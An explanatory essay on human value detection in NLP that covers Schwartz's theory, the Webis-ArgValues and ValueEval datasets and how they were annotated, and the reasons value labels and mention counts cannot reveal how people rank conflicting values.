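# What value labels on arguments reveal about how people trade off conflicting values

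## Values, priorities and the difference between naming and ranking

A human value is a belief about what is desirable that holds across situations and guides judgement. Equality, personal security and respect for tradition are common examples. People rely on values like these when they argue about what people should do, often without mentioning them. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text, have trained language models to recognise which values a text appeals to. This task, called value detection, produces a yes/no label for each value, and one text can appeal to several.

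Value labels show which values people appeal to in arguments, but they don't show a person's value priority, meaning which value that person puts first when two conflict. This soon becomes a problem for anyone who wants to learn from labelled arguments how an AI system should act on people's behalf.

### What a value is

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, take their definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has five parts:

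1. A value is a belief.
2. The belief concerns desirable end states, such as a safe country, or desirable conduct, such as honesty.
3. It reaches beyond any specific situation.
4. It guides how people choose or judge actions, other people and events.
5. It is "ordered by importance relative to other values to form a system of value priorities".

By this definition, security and independence are values. Thirst is not, because it is a bodily state rather than a belief, and neither is a liking for blue ties, because it applies only to ties.

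The first four parts can be checked for a single value, but the fifth concerns how a particular person ranks values relative to each other. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz treats this ordered system as characteristic of individuals: two people may recognise the same values but differ in how much each one matters to them. Schwartz (2022) adds that almost any action bears on more than one value, so the trade-off among competing values guides what people do. He also notes that people are seldom aware of their values until a decision brings them into conflict. People can pursue competing values for years through different acts at different times, and the ranking matters when a single act serves one value at the expense of another.

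Kiesel and colleagues illustrate the definition with the argument that social media is good for us because it makes our lives much easier, though it might make people less polite. To understand this argument, a reader has to recognise that people generally find a comfortable life desirable. Kiesel and colleagues point out that to agree with it, the reader also has to prefer a comfortable life to politeness, setting aside any other considerations about social media.

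Value detection identifies the values an argument appeals to. A perfect detector would label this argument "a comfortable life", and perhaps "politeness", but it would not rank those values. Two readers could accept every label and still disagree about whether social media is good for us, because one of them minds rudeness more than the other does.

Researchers give these tasks separate names. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes value identification, which means finding the values relevant in a context, from value system estimation, which means estimating how each person prioritises them. A value system is a set of values together with one person's ordering or weighting of them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses the same distinction to classify earlier work. It places a method for inferring the values behind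 arguments under identification, and a method that uses people's survey choices and their stated motivations under estimation.

### Labels, orderings and weights

A label names a value. An ordering ranks values, for example by placing privacy above convenience. A weight is a number for how much a value counts, which lets us compare a large effect on one value with a small effect on another.

The wording of the social-media argument suggests why an ordering of values may not be enough. Life becomes *much* easier, while people *might* become less polite. A reader who ranks politeness above comfort could still agree, because a large gain in comfort may outweigh a small and uncertain loss of politeness. Agreement requires ranking comfort first only if the higher-ranked value always wins, however little of it is at stake.

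*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a numerical example. A driver can go through the city centre, which is slightly quicker but burns a lot of fuel in congestion, or take the highway. The choice involves two values, efficiency (measured as time cost) and sustainability (measured as fuel cost). The figures are negative because they are costs, so the figure nearer to zero is better. The driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. The last row of the table extends the example to a driver who considers it three times as important.

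| | City centre | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Total with efficiency counting double | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Total with efficiency counting triple | −7.4 | −7.5 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the highway, although it is the less efficient route. The highway scores 0.3 lower than the city route on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability, and doubling the 0.3 gives only 0.6. A driver who gives efficiency three times the weight goes through the city, because the efficiency loss then counts as 0.9. The switch comes at a weight of about 2.67. Both drivers rank efficiency above sustainability, yet they choose different roads. An observer who saw only the first driver's choice might well conclude, wrongly, that this driver puts sustainability first.

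Some models avoid weights by applying the ordering strictly, so the top value decides and lower values only break ties. Both drivers would then go through the city, whatever the fuel bill. This rule suits people who would not give up any amount of a higher value for any amount of a lower one, but it poorly describes those who accept a small loss on an important value for a large gain on a less important one.

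Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of weighting values depends on the units. If fuel is measured in a unit twice as large, the sustainability figures shrink to −1.0 and −0.6. The driver for whom efficiency counts double now gets totals of −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, and switches to the city route, although nothing about the roads or the driver has changed. "Efficiency counts double" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale for each value.

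Fixing that scale is part of what the same paper calls grounding, which means specifying how far each option promotes or sets back each value. Until that is done, a label only names a value, and the name can mean different things. Fairness, to take one of the paper's examples, can mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal share of the workload in another, so two colleagues who both put fairness first may still disagree about the rota.

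*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also represents a value system with positive weights that add up to one. Only the proportions matter, so a ratio of two to one becomes two thirds and one third. Adding up weighted effects is a modelling assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe theirs as strict and leave for future work how well it captures what people actually decide.

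### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory, which researchers who work on values in text rely on heavily, predicts which values will conflict. Schwartz identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle according to the motivation behind each. Neighbouring values have similar motivations, and the further apart two values are on the circle, the more their motivations conflict.

Two axes summarise the arrangement. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence is concern for those close to oneself. The other axis runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism shares elements of openness and self-enhancement. According to Schwartz, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping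 people in need, for example, and pursuing novelty tends to undermine old customs, whereas pursuing success and pursuing power usually reinforce each other. He reports evidence for the structure from samples in 67 nations.

The circle does not rank the values. It places power opposite universalism, and a person who puts power first fits that arrangement as well as a person who puts universalism first. Schwartz observes that people may differ substantially in the importance they give to the ten values while the same oppositions and compatibilities organise them. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, a cross-country study of a scale for measuring values, explains that he calls the circle the value *structure* and the relative importance of the values to different individuals the value *hierarchy*.

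The circle also does not determine which values will clash in a given case. In the taxonomy of Kiesel and colleagues, which extends Schwartz's scheme to 54 finer values, having a comfortable life belongs to personal security and being polite belongs to interpersonal conformity. Both lie on the conservation side of the circle, where values tend to go together, but the social-media argument sets them against each other because of a fact it alleges about the technology. Values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict, but a trade-off can arise between any two values when an option promotes one at the expense of the other.

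The circle is more useful for choosing likely conflicts to ask about. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used it this way to study language models in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They assume that a priority is a relative ordering, which can be observed only when values are forced into a trade-off. They drew twelve pairs of values from opposite sides of the circle's two axes, such as power against universalism, and wrote three scenarios for each pair. They compared ten models' responses to these scenarios with the same models' answers to Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire, which measures values without setting them against each other.

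The models' apparent priorities changed between the two settings, and neighbouring values on the circle moved in opposite directions. Tradition rose in relative priority in all ten models, by an average of 0.78 on a six-point scale, while conformity fell in nine of them, with an average change of −0.99. Schwartz puts these two values in a single wedge of the circle because they share a broad goal. Benevolence rose and universalism mostly fell, although both belong to self-transcendence. Another language model, GPT-4o, assigned these scores to machine-written answers, so they are not evidence of how people rank values. They do suggest that knowing a value's position on the circle is a poor substitute for observing the trade-off.

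### Why an AI system needs priorities

If a system's designers tell it only that privacy and safety matter, it has enough guidance when it can protect both, but none for cases where protecting one means giving up some of the other. Adding more values to the list would not provide that guidance.

OpenAI faced this problem publicly in September 2025. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) names three principles, concedes that they conflict, and sets out rules that no one could have derived from the principles alone. For teenagers, the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, it will try to contact the parents and, if it can't reach them, will contact the authorities where harm is imminent. Adults get more freedom and strong privacy. When the company is unsure of someone's age, it applies the rules for teenagers, and in some cases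 it may ask for an identity document. Altman acknowledges that this compromises adults' privacy but considers it worthwhile.

The rules for adults also do more than rank the values. Privacy generally holds, but human reviewers may see the most critical cases, such as a threat to someone's life or a plan to harm others. The decision depends on how much safety is at stake, just as the driver's decision depended on the size of the fuel saving.

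Priorities may also depend on context. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who generally values freedom over safety but puts safety first during a pandemic, and they take this as a sign that the ordering itself shifts. The same behaviour could also come from fixed priorities if the pandemic changes the effects of a restriction. Suppose this person gives freedom twice the weight of safety. They would reject a restriction that removes one unit of freedom and adds one unit of safety, but accept it in a pandemic if it added three units of safety. The difference matters for a system that has to act in new situations. It can reuse stable weights and needs only a good estimate of the effects, but if the priorities themselves shift, it needs new evidence from the person in each new context.

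### Describing priorities and endorsing them

Everything so far has concerned the priorities people have. Which priorities they should have is a separate question. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) place the estimation of priorities within descriptive ethics, the study of the principles people hold, and distinguish it from normative theories such as utilitarianism, which prescribe how rational agents ought to act.

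The word "desirable" in the definition of a value can blur this distinction. A value is a belief about what is desirable, and a researcher can record the belief without sharing it. If a survey found that most people in a town put security above privacy, a larger survey could make that finding more certain, but it wouldn't show that the townspeople were right. OpenAI's ranking for teenagers is a normative decision. Altman explains that the company made it after talking with experts, and he expects some people to disagree. He does not present it as a finding about how teenagers rank their own values.

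Normative questions return when a system has to serve several people who rank values differently. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* describes an earlier method that merges individual value systems into one that stays close to all of them, with an adjustable parameter that runs from utilitarian to egalitarian. Suppose three people divide their weight between privacy and safety, and two give privacy 0.2 while the third gives it 0.8. The utilitarian setting minimises the total distance from the three and yields a privacy weight of 0.2, the same result as if the third person had not taken part. The egalitarian setting minimises the largest distance from any one person and yields 0.5. Even a perfect description of what the three people care about doesn't determine which result to use, so somebody has to choose on ethical grounds.

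## What value labels on arguments record

Webis-ArgValues-22 was the first dataset for studying the values behind arguments. Kiesel and colleagues published it along with their taxonomy of 54 values, and it contains 5,270 short arguments with value labels. Later, larger datasets kept much of its procedure, so anyone who hopes to learn people's priorities from such labels needs to know what that procedure records and leaves out.

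### Who wrote the arguments

Every argument in the dataset has a conclusion, a premise and a stance, which records whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. One argument supports "We should adopt an austerity regime" with the premise that austerity will help reduce the country's deficit. Another opposes "Rapists should be tortured" on the grounds that many rape cases registered in India are false, so torturing all the accused would mean torturing innocent people.

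About 95% of the arguments (5,020) come from IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, a collection of roughly 30,000 arguments on 71 controversial topics. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote the collection's arguments, each writing one for and one against a position on a topic. Kiesel and colleagues added 50 arguments from editorials on a pan-African news platform, 100 from the Chinese question-answering site Zhihu and 100 from an Indian website that lists pros and cons for group discussions.

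Any crowdworker who had a view on their topic therefore wrote one argument for a side they did not hold. Someone who opposed austerity, for example, still had to argue for it, using values they thought a supporter might appeal to. Even the argument for their own side may not show what motivates them, because people often choose reasons that will persuade others. The three fields recorded for each argument also don't identify its writer, so a researcher can't collect one person's arguments and look for a pattern.

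### One question for each value

Annotators read a short scenario that asked them to imagine someone arguing for or against the conclusion by stating the premise. They then answered a yes/no question for each value: "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?" Each justification began with "Because it is good to" and ended with a value, such as "have no debts" or "be creative".

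Three crowdworkers answered all 54 questions for each argument, giving 162 answers per argument and about 850,000 for the whole dataset. Annotators spent 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument on average, or roughly three seconds per value. Kiesel and colleagues accepted only workers located in the US, to ensure that they could read English well. After a trial round, they chose 27 of these workers for most of the work. They told annotators in the instructions that one to five values are typical for an argument and to avoid giving more than ten.

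The austerity argument has three labels: "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible". Each is a reasonable answer to "Why is that good?" But a label records only that an imagined speaker *might* use that value to justify the argument. The person who wrote the argument may have had just one of these values in mind, or none.

### From three answers to one label

Kiesel and colleagues merged the answers with MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses those estimates to infer the most likely answer. They ran it separately for each value. For 48 arguments the program returned more than ten values, and they cut the list by hand to the five to seven most prevalent.

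To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance matters here because most values are absent from most arguments, so annotators who almost always answered "no" would usually agree even if they hadn't read the arguments. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Average alpha across the values was 0.49, so annotators disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once, and note that annotators sometimes confused one value with another.

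After merging, most arguments carry several labels. The US arguments average about 4.3 values each, based on the reported frequencies. An argument's labels can be quite varied. For example, a comfortable life, a stable society and equality are all labels on the argument that South Africa's COVID-19 lockdown was too strict because its economic effects were worst for people who were already vulnerable.

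### What the labels leave out

The labels on an argument form an unordered set. Nothing marks "have no debts" as the main reason for austerity and "be responsible" as an afterthought, although many readers would see the argument that way. The labels also don't record how much each value matters to the argument, so a value that the whole argument depends on gets the same label as one it touches on only in passing.

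The labels also don't record whether the annotators found the argument convincing or thought the country should adopt austerity, because nobody asked them. An annotator could detest austerity and still correctly answer "yes" to all three values.

Kiesel and colleagues recognise part of this gap and suggest ranking the annotated values by importance as a later step. They expect a ranking to help in certain uses, especially at the higher levels of their taxonomy, probably because labels at those levels give so little information without one. One level divides values into those with a personal focus and those with a social focus. Most arguments carry both labels, and only a ranking could show which focus dominates.

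Even that ranking might not reveal anyone's priorities. A crowdworker who puts equality first, and opposes austerity for that reason, could still write an argument for austerity in which "have no debts" is the most important value. For data on priorities, Kiesel and colleagues point to the World Values Survey, in which people report their priorities directly. They were able to link 41 of their 54 values to it.

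### Larger datasets

In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) extended the dataset to 9,324 arguments. They used the same taxonomy and question, and 13 of the original 27 annotators returned. Agreement on the new arguments was somewhat lower, with an alpha of 0.41.

The sources became more varied, but 79% of the arguments still come from the collection in which crowdworkers argued both sides. The next largest group, 1,098 arguments, seems more useful for studying people's own values. It comes from the Conference on the Future of Europe, an online platform where members of the public commented on proposals about the EU. The researchers chose comments whose writers had marked their own opinion of the proposal, so the values in these arguments are more likely to be ones the writers would endorse.

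Another 279 arguments come from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts. To keep the two sides balanced, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues reworded a few statements so that they opposed the conclusion, so the values in those statements can't be evidence of what the original speaker cared about. The researchers also warn that the annotators, who were Westerners, may have misread values implied by writers from other cultures.

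Almost every argument (94%) has at least two values. Only 18 have none, which the paper takes to mean that they involve no ethical judgement. That explanation fits some of them, such as a remark about how cold a vaccine has to be during transport. It is harder to accept for a passage from the Nahj al-Balagha that urges the reader to be friendly and kind to everyone, because the taxonomy includes "be loving" and "be helpful".

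The next dataset in the series, ValueEval'24, replaced arguments with single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Yeste and Rosso (2026) count 74,231 sentences from 2,648 documents in the English version, most of it machine-translated from eight other languages (*Human Values in a Single Sentence*). About 89% of the documents are news articles. Annotators chose from 19 values and marked whether the sentence presents each chosen value as attained or constrained. About half of the sentences express no value, and few express more than one.

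News makes it even less clear whose values the labels describe. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) discusses a sentence, labeled societal security, in which a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. The value is presumably part of the minister's argument, but the label is attached to a sentence that a journalist wrote.

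### How to read the accuracy scores

Researchers usually report how well a model detects values as a macro F1 score. Suppose annotators labelled 100 arguments, and 40 of them appeal to security but only four to humility. A model then labels the same arguments:

| | Security | Humility |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments with the label | 40 | 4 |
| Arguments the model marks | 40 | 2 |
| Correct marks | 32 | 1 |
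| Precision (correct marks ÷ all marks) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recall (correct marks ÷ arguments with the label) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Correct yes/no answers | 84% | 96% |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so rare values count as much as common ones. Here it is (0.80 + 0.33) ÷ 2, or about 0.57.

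The last row shows why researchers prefer F1 to the share of correct answers. The model gets 96% of its answers about humility right, but a model that never marked humility would also get 96% right.

### Detection from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the labelled US arguments. It reached a macro F1 of 0.25 on the 54 values, compared with 0.16 for giving every argument all 54 labels. Some values were much easier than others, and BERT scored 0.81 on "Have good health". Its average precision was 0.40, which the researchers considered clearly too low for practical use, and its average recall was 0.19.

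A competition, SemEval-2023 Task 4, used the extended dataset. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023) describes the winning system, which averaged the predictions of 12 models and scored 0.56. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.25, because the competition used 20 broad value categories instead of the 54 values, and broad categories are easier to detect. BERT itself had scored 0.34 on the categories in 2022. The competition also averaged precision and recall across labels before combining them, which would change the 0.57 in the example above to 0.58.

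Mirzakhmedova and colleagues provide a fairer comparison with the 2022 result. They trained a newer model, Llama-2-7B, on the extended dataset. It scored 0.38 on the 54 values, while BERT scored 0.26 on the same test.

Scores fell when the type of text changed. The winning system, by Schroter and colleagues, dropped from 0.56 to 0.34 on the religious texts and to 0.25 on editorials from *The New York Times*. Anyone labeling a new collection of arguments should expect a similar drop until they have checked the model on a sample from that collection.

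The best English entry in the 2024 competition scored about 0.28 on the news and manifesto sentences. Yeste and Rosso matched this with a standard model. They then raised the score to 0.315 just by lowering the probability required to assign a label, since a model seldom gives a rare value a probability above 50%. Combining several models gave 0.332, their best result on the 19 values.

Larger general-purpose language models did no better when Yeste and Rosso compared different inputs and model types. A relatively small model trained on the task scored 0.314 when given the surrounding document and notes on what the values mean. The best of three large language models scored 0.241 without such training. All three were open models released in 2024 and 2025, and Yeste and Rosso describe their scores as a floor because examples or better prompts might have improved them. The result is therefore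 weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Models do better on coarser questions. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.58 for telling apart two broad groups of values, those concerned with growth and those concerned with self-protection. *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, by the same researchers, reports an F1 of 0.73 for detecting whether a sentence expresses any value at all, but answering "yes" every time would score about 0.67, since about half of the sentences express a value. All of these 2026 results come from the same two researchers and the same corpus, so they amount to one line of evidence.

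Uneven accuracy can distort comparisons between values. The model in the table above marks security exactly as often as the annotators did, but humility only half as often. Counting its labels would therefore understate how often the writers appealed to humility.

### When annotators disagree

All of these scores treat the merged label as the right answer. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) examined the individual answers behind the extended dataset to see whether the disagreements are meaningful.

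One example is an argument for a multi-party political system on the grounds that it would bring "many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". Two annotators connected it with different values, and neither was obviously mistaken. One chose universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal opportunity to take part. The other chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because more parties would solve problems more effectively and so make citizens safer.

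For their experiments, Homayounirad and colleagues selected eight frequent value categories and the four annotators with the most labelled arguments in common. They counted an argument as subjective for a value if the four annotators did not all agree. Achievement was the most disputed category, with about 26% of arguments counted as subjective. Dependability, a form of benevolence, was the least disputed, at about 10%.

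Disagreement on even 10% of arguments is high for a rare value, because annotators agree on such a value mainly by all leaving it out. Only about 13% of arguments in the full dataset carry a dependability label, so for values like this one, disputed cases may be nearly as common as labelled ones, although the two percentages come from different samples.

Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that people dispute achievement more because it is tied to personal goals and experience, whereas universalism rests on principles that people share more widely. Their figures support this only weakly. People disputed the universalism category in about 19% of arguments, almost as often as the category for wealth and resources (20%) and more often than either form of benevolence.

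Annotators may also have disagreed because they made mistakes. They had about three seconds for each value, and Kiesel and colleagues had already blamed the number of values for much of the confusion. Homayounirad and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate differences in interpretation from mistakes, but they did find that disagreement is partly predictable from the text. A model they trained to recognise disputed arguments reached an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Purely random mistakes wouldn't be predictable, but annotators who regularly confuse two similar values would also produce a predictable pattern, so the result doesn't show that the disagreements reflect what people care about.

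Predicting each annotator's labels and then comparing them worked much worse, with a best average F1 of 0.36. Part of that gap may come from the data, because the researchers balanced disputed and undisputed arguments for the first method but could not for the second.

Merging the answers hides all of this. A merged "yes" looks the same whether three annotators agreed or they disagreed and the program chose between their answers. In the extended dataset, one of the researchers, an expert on values, also reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers had disagreed, so one person's judgment settled those labels. Users of the dataset can recover some of this information by working with the individual answers, as Homayounirad and colleagues did.

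The individual answers don't show the annotators' own priorities, because the question was about somebody else's justification. People who care a great deal about equality may hear it in more arguments, but this dataset can't be used to test that because nobody recorded what the annotators valued.

Replacing several annotators with a language model doesn't reliably recover the pattern of their disagreement either. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compares models with experts who inferred Schwartz's values from interviews. Qwen's uncertainty most resembled the experts' disagreement, but the correlation was only 0.457.

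Value labels may also be least reliable for texts that involve more than one value, which are the texts where a trade-off could appear. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), language models assigned Schwartz's values to the morals of stories. The models tended to agree when a moral stated its value openly, as with cooperation or sacrifice, and to disagree when it could plausibly evoke several values. Human annotators may show the same pattern.

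## Why labels and their frequencies do not fix priorities

In the earlier argument that social media is good for us, the writer puts a comfortable life ahead of politeness. Another writer could agree that social media makes life easier and people less polite, but conclude that it is bad for us. Both writers mention the same two values but rank them in opposite orders.

### Same labels, opposite priorities

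This pair shows that value labels can't determine priorities. If they could, there would be a rule that takes the labels on a person's arguments and returns that person's ordering of values.

1. If annotators label every value an argument mentions, both arguments get the labels "a comfortable life" and "politeness".
2. A rule gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it returns the same ordering for both writers.
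3. The writers have opposite orderings, so the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

Even a perfect classifier would give the two arguments identical labels, so better value detection wouldn't help. More arguments wouldn't help either. If the first writer produced a thousand arguments, each giving up one value for another, someone with the reverse ordering could write a thousand that mention the same values and reach the opposite conclusions. Statisticians say that data do not identify a quantity when two different answers would produce the same data, however large the sample.

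A rule could guess correctly more often than not if we knew that most people put comfort first, but we couldn't learn that from the labels.

The proof also assumes that each conclusion reflects how its writer ranks the two values. A conclusion might instead reflect how large the writer thinks each effect is, as with the driver who took the highway despite ranking efficiency first. Labels don't record effect sizes, so this possibility makes priorities even harder to recover.

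Anyone who reads the two sentences can see which value prevailed in each, but that information is lost when an annotator or a classifier reduces a sentence to a set of labels.

### What different labelling rules keep

Some annotators label only the values that justify an argument's conclusion, rather than every value it mentions. The question behind Webis-ArgValues-22, "Why is that good?", encourages this. The table applies both rules to the two arguments and to a simpler third one.

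| Argument | Value the writer puts first | Labels for every value mentioned | Labels for justifying values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is easier, though people are less polite, so social media is good | Comfort | Comfort, politeness | Comfort |
| Life is easier, but people are less polite, so social media is bad | Politeness | Comfort, politeness | Politeness |
| Life is easier, so social media is good | Could be either | Comfort | Comfort |

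The narrower rule gives the first two arguments different labels, but a label still doesn't show that one value won out over another, because the losing value gets no label. The third writer may think that social media has no effect on manners. This person could care far more about politeness than about comfort, and would condemn social media if it made people rude. Yet the first and third arguments have the same single label, so the proof applies again.

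*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses a strict version of the narrower rule. Under its prompt for detecting values, a language model should count a value as present only if removing it would change the final recommendation, and should leave it out when unsure. An outweighed value can't pass this test, even though the prompt lists trade-offs among the things to look for, because removing it would only strengthen the recommendation. Taken literally, the test can also exclude values that justify the conclusion. If an argument contains two reasons and either would be enough, removing one doesn't change the recommendation, so neither value counts.

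A dataset that labeled both the values a writer mentions and the values the writer uses as justifications would come closer to showing priorities. Both sets of labels are needed to find the values a writer mentions but doesn't use as justifications, which may be ones the writer chose to sacrifice.

### Two values seldom appear in the same sentence

Labelling every value mentioned at least preserves some evidence that two values came up together. But in news articles and political manifestos, two values seldom appear in the same sentence. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that 23,062 of the 44,758 training sentences in ValueEval'24 carry at least one value, but only 2,640 carry more than one, which is about 6% of all the sentences and 11% of those that express a value.

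Many of these 2,640 sentences may not involve a trade-off. A sentence could praise a law for making the streets safer and protecting the environment, so that both values support the same conclusion. Yeste and Rosso also combine the marks for attained and constrained values into a single mark for presence, so a sentence about giving up freedom for security gets the same labels as one about giving up security for freedom.

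Splitting texts into sentences probably hides some conflicts, because writers often put a concession in a separate sentence. A researcher could combine the labels from a whole document, but a news article may quote several people, so the combined values may not all belong to one person.

Some methods for improving value detection could make conflicts even harder to find. Yeste and Rosso add a step to a trained classifier that chooses all the labels for a sentence together. It favours combinations of neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and requires stronger evidence to assign values from opposite sides together. The resulting labels fit Schwartz's theory better, with no loss in F1. But the classifier becomes less likely to mark both values in sentences that appeal to opposing ones, which are the sentences researchers studying priorities most need. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that real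 texts express conflict and compromise, so they penalise such combinations rather than forbid them.

### Counting how often people mention each value

The usual way around these problems is to collect many texts by the same person and count how often each value appears. If someone keeps appealing to liberty, it seems reasonable to infer that liberty matters a great deal to them. Counting is still a rule that turns labels into an ordering, so it can't be right for everyone. It could be right for most people if they mostly write about the values they put first.

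The value a person invokes most often may not be the one she puts first when values conflict. For example, suppose a woman writes 20 arguments. Fifteen are about book bans, dress codes and similar topics that involve liberty but not safety. The other five are about seat belts, speed limits and other topics where the two values conflict. She sides with safety in all five, while admitting that each measure restricts liberty somewhat.

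| | Number of arguments | Labels for justifying values only | Labels for every value mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only liberty at stake | 15 | Liberty | Liberty |
| Liberty and safety clash, and she chooses safety | 5 | Safety | Liberty, safety |
| Total mentions of liberty | | 15 | 20 |
| Total mentions of safety | | 5 | 5 |

Liberty labels outnumber safety labels three to one, although she chooses safety whenever she has to give up one for the other. Labelling every value she mentions makes the result worse, at four to one, because each concession adds another liberty label.

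Another person with the same count of fifteen to five could really put liberty first. Some of this person's fifteen liberty arguments might oppose safety measures, and the five about safety might deal with hazards like faulty wiring, where liberty isn't at stake.

### What drives the counts

How often people mention a value depends heavily on the topic, so the count can change while their priorities stay the same. Suppose a man appeals to security in half of his comments about crime and in one in twenty of his comments about schools. He appeals to security 41 times if he writes 80 comments about crime and 20 about schools, but 14 times if he writes 20 about crime and 80 about schools.

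The topic also affects which values come up in real conversations. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people had casual chats with a language model, which was then used to estimate their values. A chat about a visit to a rodeo brought out stimulation and tradition, while another participant's guilt about a PhD brought out achievement and self-direction. Participants also filled in a questionnaire with three items for each of 19 values, which gave every value the same chance to come up, unlike a chat about a rodeo.

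Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, found a similar pattern when they measured values in more than 11,000 Reddit communities. The top scorers for achievement included a community about résumés, and those for benevolence included one for people grieving for their pets. Communities for religion and for atheism both scored near the top for tradition. People can hardly discuss religion without mentioning tradition, so both communities could score high even if their members give tradition different priorities.

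The values people appeal to can also depend on their audience. *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics* (2024) recounts Schwartz's view that people communicate their values to gain cooperation and coordinate their efforts. Someone who wants cooperation has a reason to appeal to values the listener holds. A campaigner who wants to save a forest for its own sake may talk to the town council about tourism and jobs, and a count of the values in her speeches would suggest that she cares most about money.

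People may also leave out values that everyone present already shares. Doctors choosing between two treatments have little reason to remind one another that health is good, so they may talk mainly about cost and convenience. Health could still be the value they are least willing to sacrifice. Borenstein and colleagues found that communities devoted to debate expressed values especially strongly, while a community about growing crystals expressed them very little. Crystal growers presumably have priorities too, but the subject seldom gives them reason to argue about values.

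How often people mention a value can differ from how highly they prioritize it. For the master's thesis *Uncovering Value Dynamics in Conversations Using Computational Methods*, Chopra (2025) sent a survey to 50 participants before a leadership conference and then used software to detect values in the conference discussions. Participants gave social values, such as health and privacy, a high priority in the survey, but these values came up much less often in the discussions. Ecological values came up more often than the survey would suggest.

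Chopra doesn't try to explain this gap. The topic may explain part of it, because sustainability was a conference theme and the only ecological value the software could detect. The software was an early, unvalidated prototype, and it assigned a value to every utterance, however poor the match. The comparison was also between groups, so it can't show whether any individual's mentions differed from their priorities.

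Some of these influences matter less when people explain their own choices among the same options. This may be why counting labels worked well in a Dutch energy survey analysed by Liscio and colleagues, who assume that people mention the values that support their choice.

### Intensity scores

Graded scores may not reveal priorities any better than yes/no labels do. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to compare AI-generated debates with human debates. The study took 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates and had five AI systems debate them. A separate AI annotator then read each premise together with the claim it supported, and gave each of Schwartz's ten values a score from 0 to 1.

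A high score means the text clearly expresses or strongly implies the value, a middling score means it implies the value indirectly, and a low score means the value is barely relevant or absent. Li and colleagues tell the annotator not to infer the speaker's private beliefs, and they apply the same limit when they interpret the human debates.

The scores therefore measure how clearly a text expresses a value, which can be quite different from how much the value counts in the decision. Suppose someone says, "Generations fought for our freedom and I treasure it, but the lockdown was right because fewer people fell ill." An annotator could reasonably give freedom 0.9 and security 0.6, since the speaker praises freedom at length and only implies security. But the speaker chose security, so a researcher who used the scores as weights would get the priority backwards.

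Li and colleagues also divide each score by the total for all ten values. If the other eight values score zero, freedom gets a share of 0.6 and security gets 0.4. These shares only describe how the text's appeals divide among the values, though they look even more like weights than the scores do. Dividing also removes information about strength, since two values get equal shares whether both score 0.9 or both score 0.1.

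The study gives another reason to distinguish expressing values from prioritizing them. Li and colleagues asked 120 judges from university debate teams to assess debates without knowing who or what had produced them. The judges rated GPT-5.4's debates slightly higher than the human ones for how clearly they expressed values (6.01 against 5.77 out of 7), but rated the human debates higher for keeping to a focused set of values. They chose the human debate as more focused in 74% of the head-to-head comparisons that included one.

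Even when a speaker in a competitive debate keeps the focus on one value, they may not put it first themselves, because speakers argue for an assigned side.

It is also unclear how much the differences between scores mean. To check the annotator, Li and colleagues had three people give yes/no labels to each argument in a sample, and kept the labels that at least two of them chose. The annotator matched these labels well, with an F1 of 0.82. But people who only answer yes or no can't confirm that a value with a score of 0.8 is more strongly expressed than one with a score of 0.5.

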